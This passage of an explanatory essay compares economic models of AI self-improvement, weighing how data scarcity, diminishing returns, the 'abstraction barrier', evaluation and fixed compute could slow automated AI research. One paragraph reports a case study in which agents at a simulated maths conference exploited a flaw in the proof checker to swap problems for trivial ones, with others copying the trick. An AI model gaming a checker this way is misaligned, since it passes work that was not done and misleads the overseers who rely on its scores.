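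A permanent slowdown would lower r, as Davidson accepts for compute. r would also fall if a given growth in research effort permanently produced less improvement in data. In Patel and Han's experiment with web datasets, better data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that share applied to software progress generally and r were 1.2, a permanent fall of a quarter in data's contribution would lower r to 1. If r were 1.9, data's contribution would have to fall by more than 70% to have the same effect. The two-thirds share is only illustrative because the experiment was so limited.

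Davidson's conclusion is therefore fairly safe if r is well above 1, but fragile if r is only slightly above 1. The factor of two is his judgement rather than a measurement.

### How DeepMind researchers and Chan and colleagues judge the limits

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also expect data to slow progress without stopping it. Their forecast of effective compute multiplies three yearly gains, 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms, for a product they round down to tenfold. The forecast has no factor for data, which they discuss separately as one of seven possible obstacles. They call data a friction rather than a fundamental blocker if companies can use extra compute to generate it at a similar pace to everything else. For the coming years, they claim only that it is possible that data will cause no slowdown.

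Genewein and colleagues also describe a form of self-improvement that works through data. AI systems produce tools, proofs, papers and worked solutions, which later systems can look up or train on. They compare this to human culture, which has recently made people more capable far faster than genetic change has. In this account the self-improvement loop produces data as well as using it, whereas most takeoff models treat data at most as an input that training uses up.

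One optimistic view of diminishing returns is that harder research is perhaps only a minor friction, because a company with automated researchers could start 20 times as many copies within hours or weeks. That is a larger increase in research effort than Moore's law has required since the early 1970s. But a one-off increase offsets diminishing returns only for a while. If each doubling of research effort supports 1.2 doublings of efficiency (an r of 1.2), 20 times the effort supports a 36-fold gain in efficiency before progress slows. That is a little over three years of progress if efficiency triples each year. After that, the company needs more copies again to keep up the pace. The copies would also have to produce different ideas and find chips to test them on.

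Genewein and colleagues take the quality of ideas more seriously. They discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from one of the group, Alexander Lerchner, that current models learn from concepts people have already formed and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity.

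If the barrier is real, AI would have to test new concepts against the physical world, and self-improvement could slow to the pace of ordinary experiments. Large groups of AI systems might still surpass human organisations, even if no single system did. The barrier may matter less for AI research than for physics, since a new training method is a program that AI can test in a data centre. Nobody has run the pre-Newtonian experiment, so the hypothesis rests mostly on intuition.

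They consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. AI systems are outgrowing tests faster and faster, and beyond human level there are no human solutions to compare with. In one case study they describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a flaw in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating to the organisers and started a boycott, but could not stop it. If scoring gets harder as AI improves, data scarcity will limit self-improvement more.

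Chan and colleagues think that how much data limits progress depends on the field. AI research is a favourable case because AI agents can quickly test changes to their own training, while biology may need slow and costly experiments. They don't estimate the size of the effect. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much data constrains their progress, which would help replace such judgements with measurements.

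The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups overlap. Davidson, Eth, Korinek and Thore Graepel all co-wrote the paper with Chan. Graepel also worked with Genewein, and Korinek helped write the innovation-network model. Many of the groups' estimates of r also come from the same few datasets.

### Assumptions that divide the models from the sceptics

In nearly all the models, ideas never run out before software reaches its limit. Each improvement takes somewhat more research effort than the last, but enough researchers can always find it. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, by contrast, AI eventually finds no more improvements, however much effort goes into the search. Sceptics such as Tom Reed doubt that automated researchers can reach a new paradigm just by adding more effort.

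Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem with scale. The usual models multiply software efficiency A by training compute T to get capability, so better algorithms always help. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability until the company has more compute. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could then discover excellent algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. But past ideas may have favoured large training runs only because companies kept buying chips and looked for ideas that would use them. Researchers with a fixed stock would have reason to look for ideas that don't depend on more chips, as university groups already do.

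The models also extrapolate from much slower growth than they predict. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence no matter how many researchers there are. At ordinary speeds, a field has time to take in data and ideas from outside. Language-model researchers borrowed residual connections from computer vision, and their companies hired experts from banks and hospitals to write training data. The historical estimates of r include the effect of this outside help. If AI research sped up tenfold while other fields stayed at their usual pace, it would receive a tenth as much outside data and ideas for each year's worth of progress at the old speed.
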